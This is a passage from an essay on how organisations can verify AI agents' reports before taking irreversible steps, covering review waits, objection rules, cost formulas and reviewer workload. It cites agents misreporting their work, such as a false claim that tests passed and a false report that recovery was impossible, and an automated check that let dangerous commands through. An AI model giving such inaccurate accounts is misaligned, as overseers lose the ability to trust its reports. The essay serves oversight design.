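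Their calculation is a good objection to using the wait to slow AI development. It matters less if the wait is meant to give someone time to find a fault before a particular model starts work. In that case, what happens on day 59 matters more than the total delay. If an evaluator has found something alarming and the company may still go ahead the next morning, the wait has only postponed the decision. An objection should therefore be able to extend the wait.

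### Rules for acting on an agent's report

The election cases and the AI evidence both support a rule that nobody should take an irreversible step because of a claim that only its maker has checked. Voters can't follow this rule because votes are irreversible and the date of polling day is fixed, but most organisations can. Often the simplest way is to make the step reversible, for instance by locking an old database for a month before deleting it. Somebody other than the agent has to decide whether a step can be undone, because the agent's answer is itself a claim that needs checking. Replit's agent reported that recovery was impossible when it was possible, but it would be far more dangerous for an agent to report that recovery was possible when it wasn't.

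Any freeze needs an exception for corrections, much as Ireland's reform left broadcasters free to answer late falsehoods. People should be free to state objections at any time, and even an evaluator bound by confidentiality should always be allowed to tell at least one person who has the power to act. Repairs are riskier than objections, because restoring last night's backup may erase this morning's orders. During a freeze, an engineer could restore the backup to a separate location and compare it with the live data before replacing anything.

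Agents should also supply evidence that somebody else can check quickly. A claim that "all tests passed" should come with the command, its full output, the time and a fingerprint of the exact files it ran on, all recorded by the system rather than written by the agent. The fingerprint matters because genuine evidence can describe a different version of the files. In *AgentSWE*, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Verifying a quotation in a debate has a similar limitation, because it confirms that the words are in the story but not that they appear where the debater implies.

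Software can do much of this checking once the records exist. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's logs. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. Telling the detector's underlying model what kinds of misreporting to look for raised its score by about 13 points over simply asking it whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

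If nobody has checked a claim before time runs out, the default should be to wait. The blockchain networks instead accept any claim that nobody disputes. That is reasonable for them, because the data are public, anyone can recompute the balances, and a successful challenger can earn money. Few companies meet these conditions when an agent submits a report at six on a Friday, so they should not treat silence as consent when it might only mean that everyone has gone home.

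### What waiting costs

Waiting for a check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the delay. That expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the report is false, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal this in time, and *L* is the loss from acting on the false report. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a database copy reported as complete is not, a check would catch four in five such faults, and the loss would be €200,000. Waiting would prevent an expected loss of €8,000, while storing the original for another day would cost perhaps €20.

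When an agent reports that an intruder is copying customer records and asks to disconnect a server, a day's delay could be ruinous. But disconnecting a server is reversible, so the company can act at once and check afterwards, losing an hour's business if the report was wrong. Many emergencies allow a temporary step of this kind. For the few that don't, somebody should have authority to go ahead without a check and a duty to explain the decision later, so that people don't claim urgency just to avoid checks.

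Reviewers are scarcer than time. Someone who can spend six hours a day on checks, at 20 minutes each, can complete 18. If her agents make 400 requests a day, she can properly examine fewer than one in twenty, and the evidence from Claude Code suggests that she will approve the rest without a proper check. The rule about irreversible steps is practical only if such steps are rare. Automated checks can handle routine requests, which leaves her a few decisions large enough to hold her attention. But Anthropic's automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its test, so a company that relies on one still needs backups.

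People can also object just to cause delay. In an earlier design of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, an attacker willing to lose one deposit after another could keep opening disputes and hold up withdrawals. For years the network let only approved participants join disputes. In 2025 it introduced a system that settles all challenges to a claim together, within a fixed time limit, however many accounts the attacker uses.

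Requiring a deposit with each objection suits settings where objectors are anonymous and have money, but it would deter a junior engineer or a small nonprofit with a sound objection. A company could instead require each objection to identify the claim it disputes and the evidence against that claim, and give a reviewer a few hours to decide whether the objection justifies a longer delay. Delays for several objections to the same report should run at the same time.

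Companies can stall as well. If an evaluator can't publish her findings until lawyers settle the redactions, slow legal review has the same effect as a ban on publishing. The AI system's release could also wait until the company has stated its redactions and the evaluator has delivered her findings to the decision-makers. Stalling would then delay the company's own release, which would give it a reason to answer quickly.
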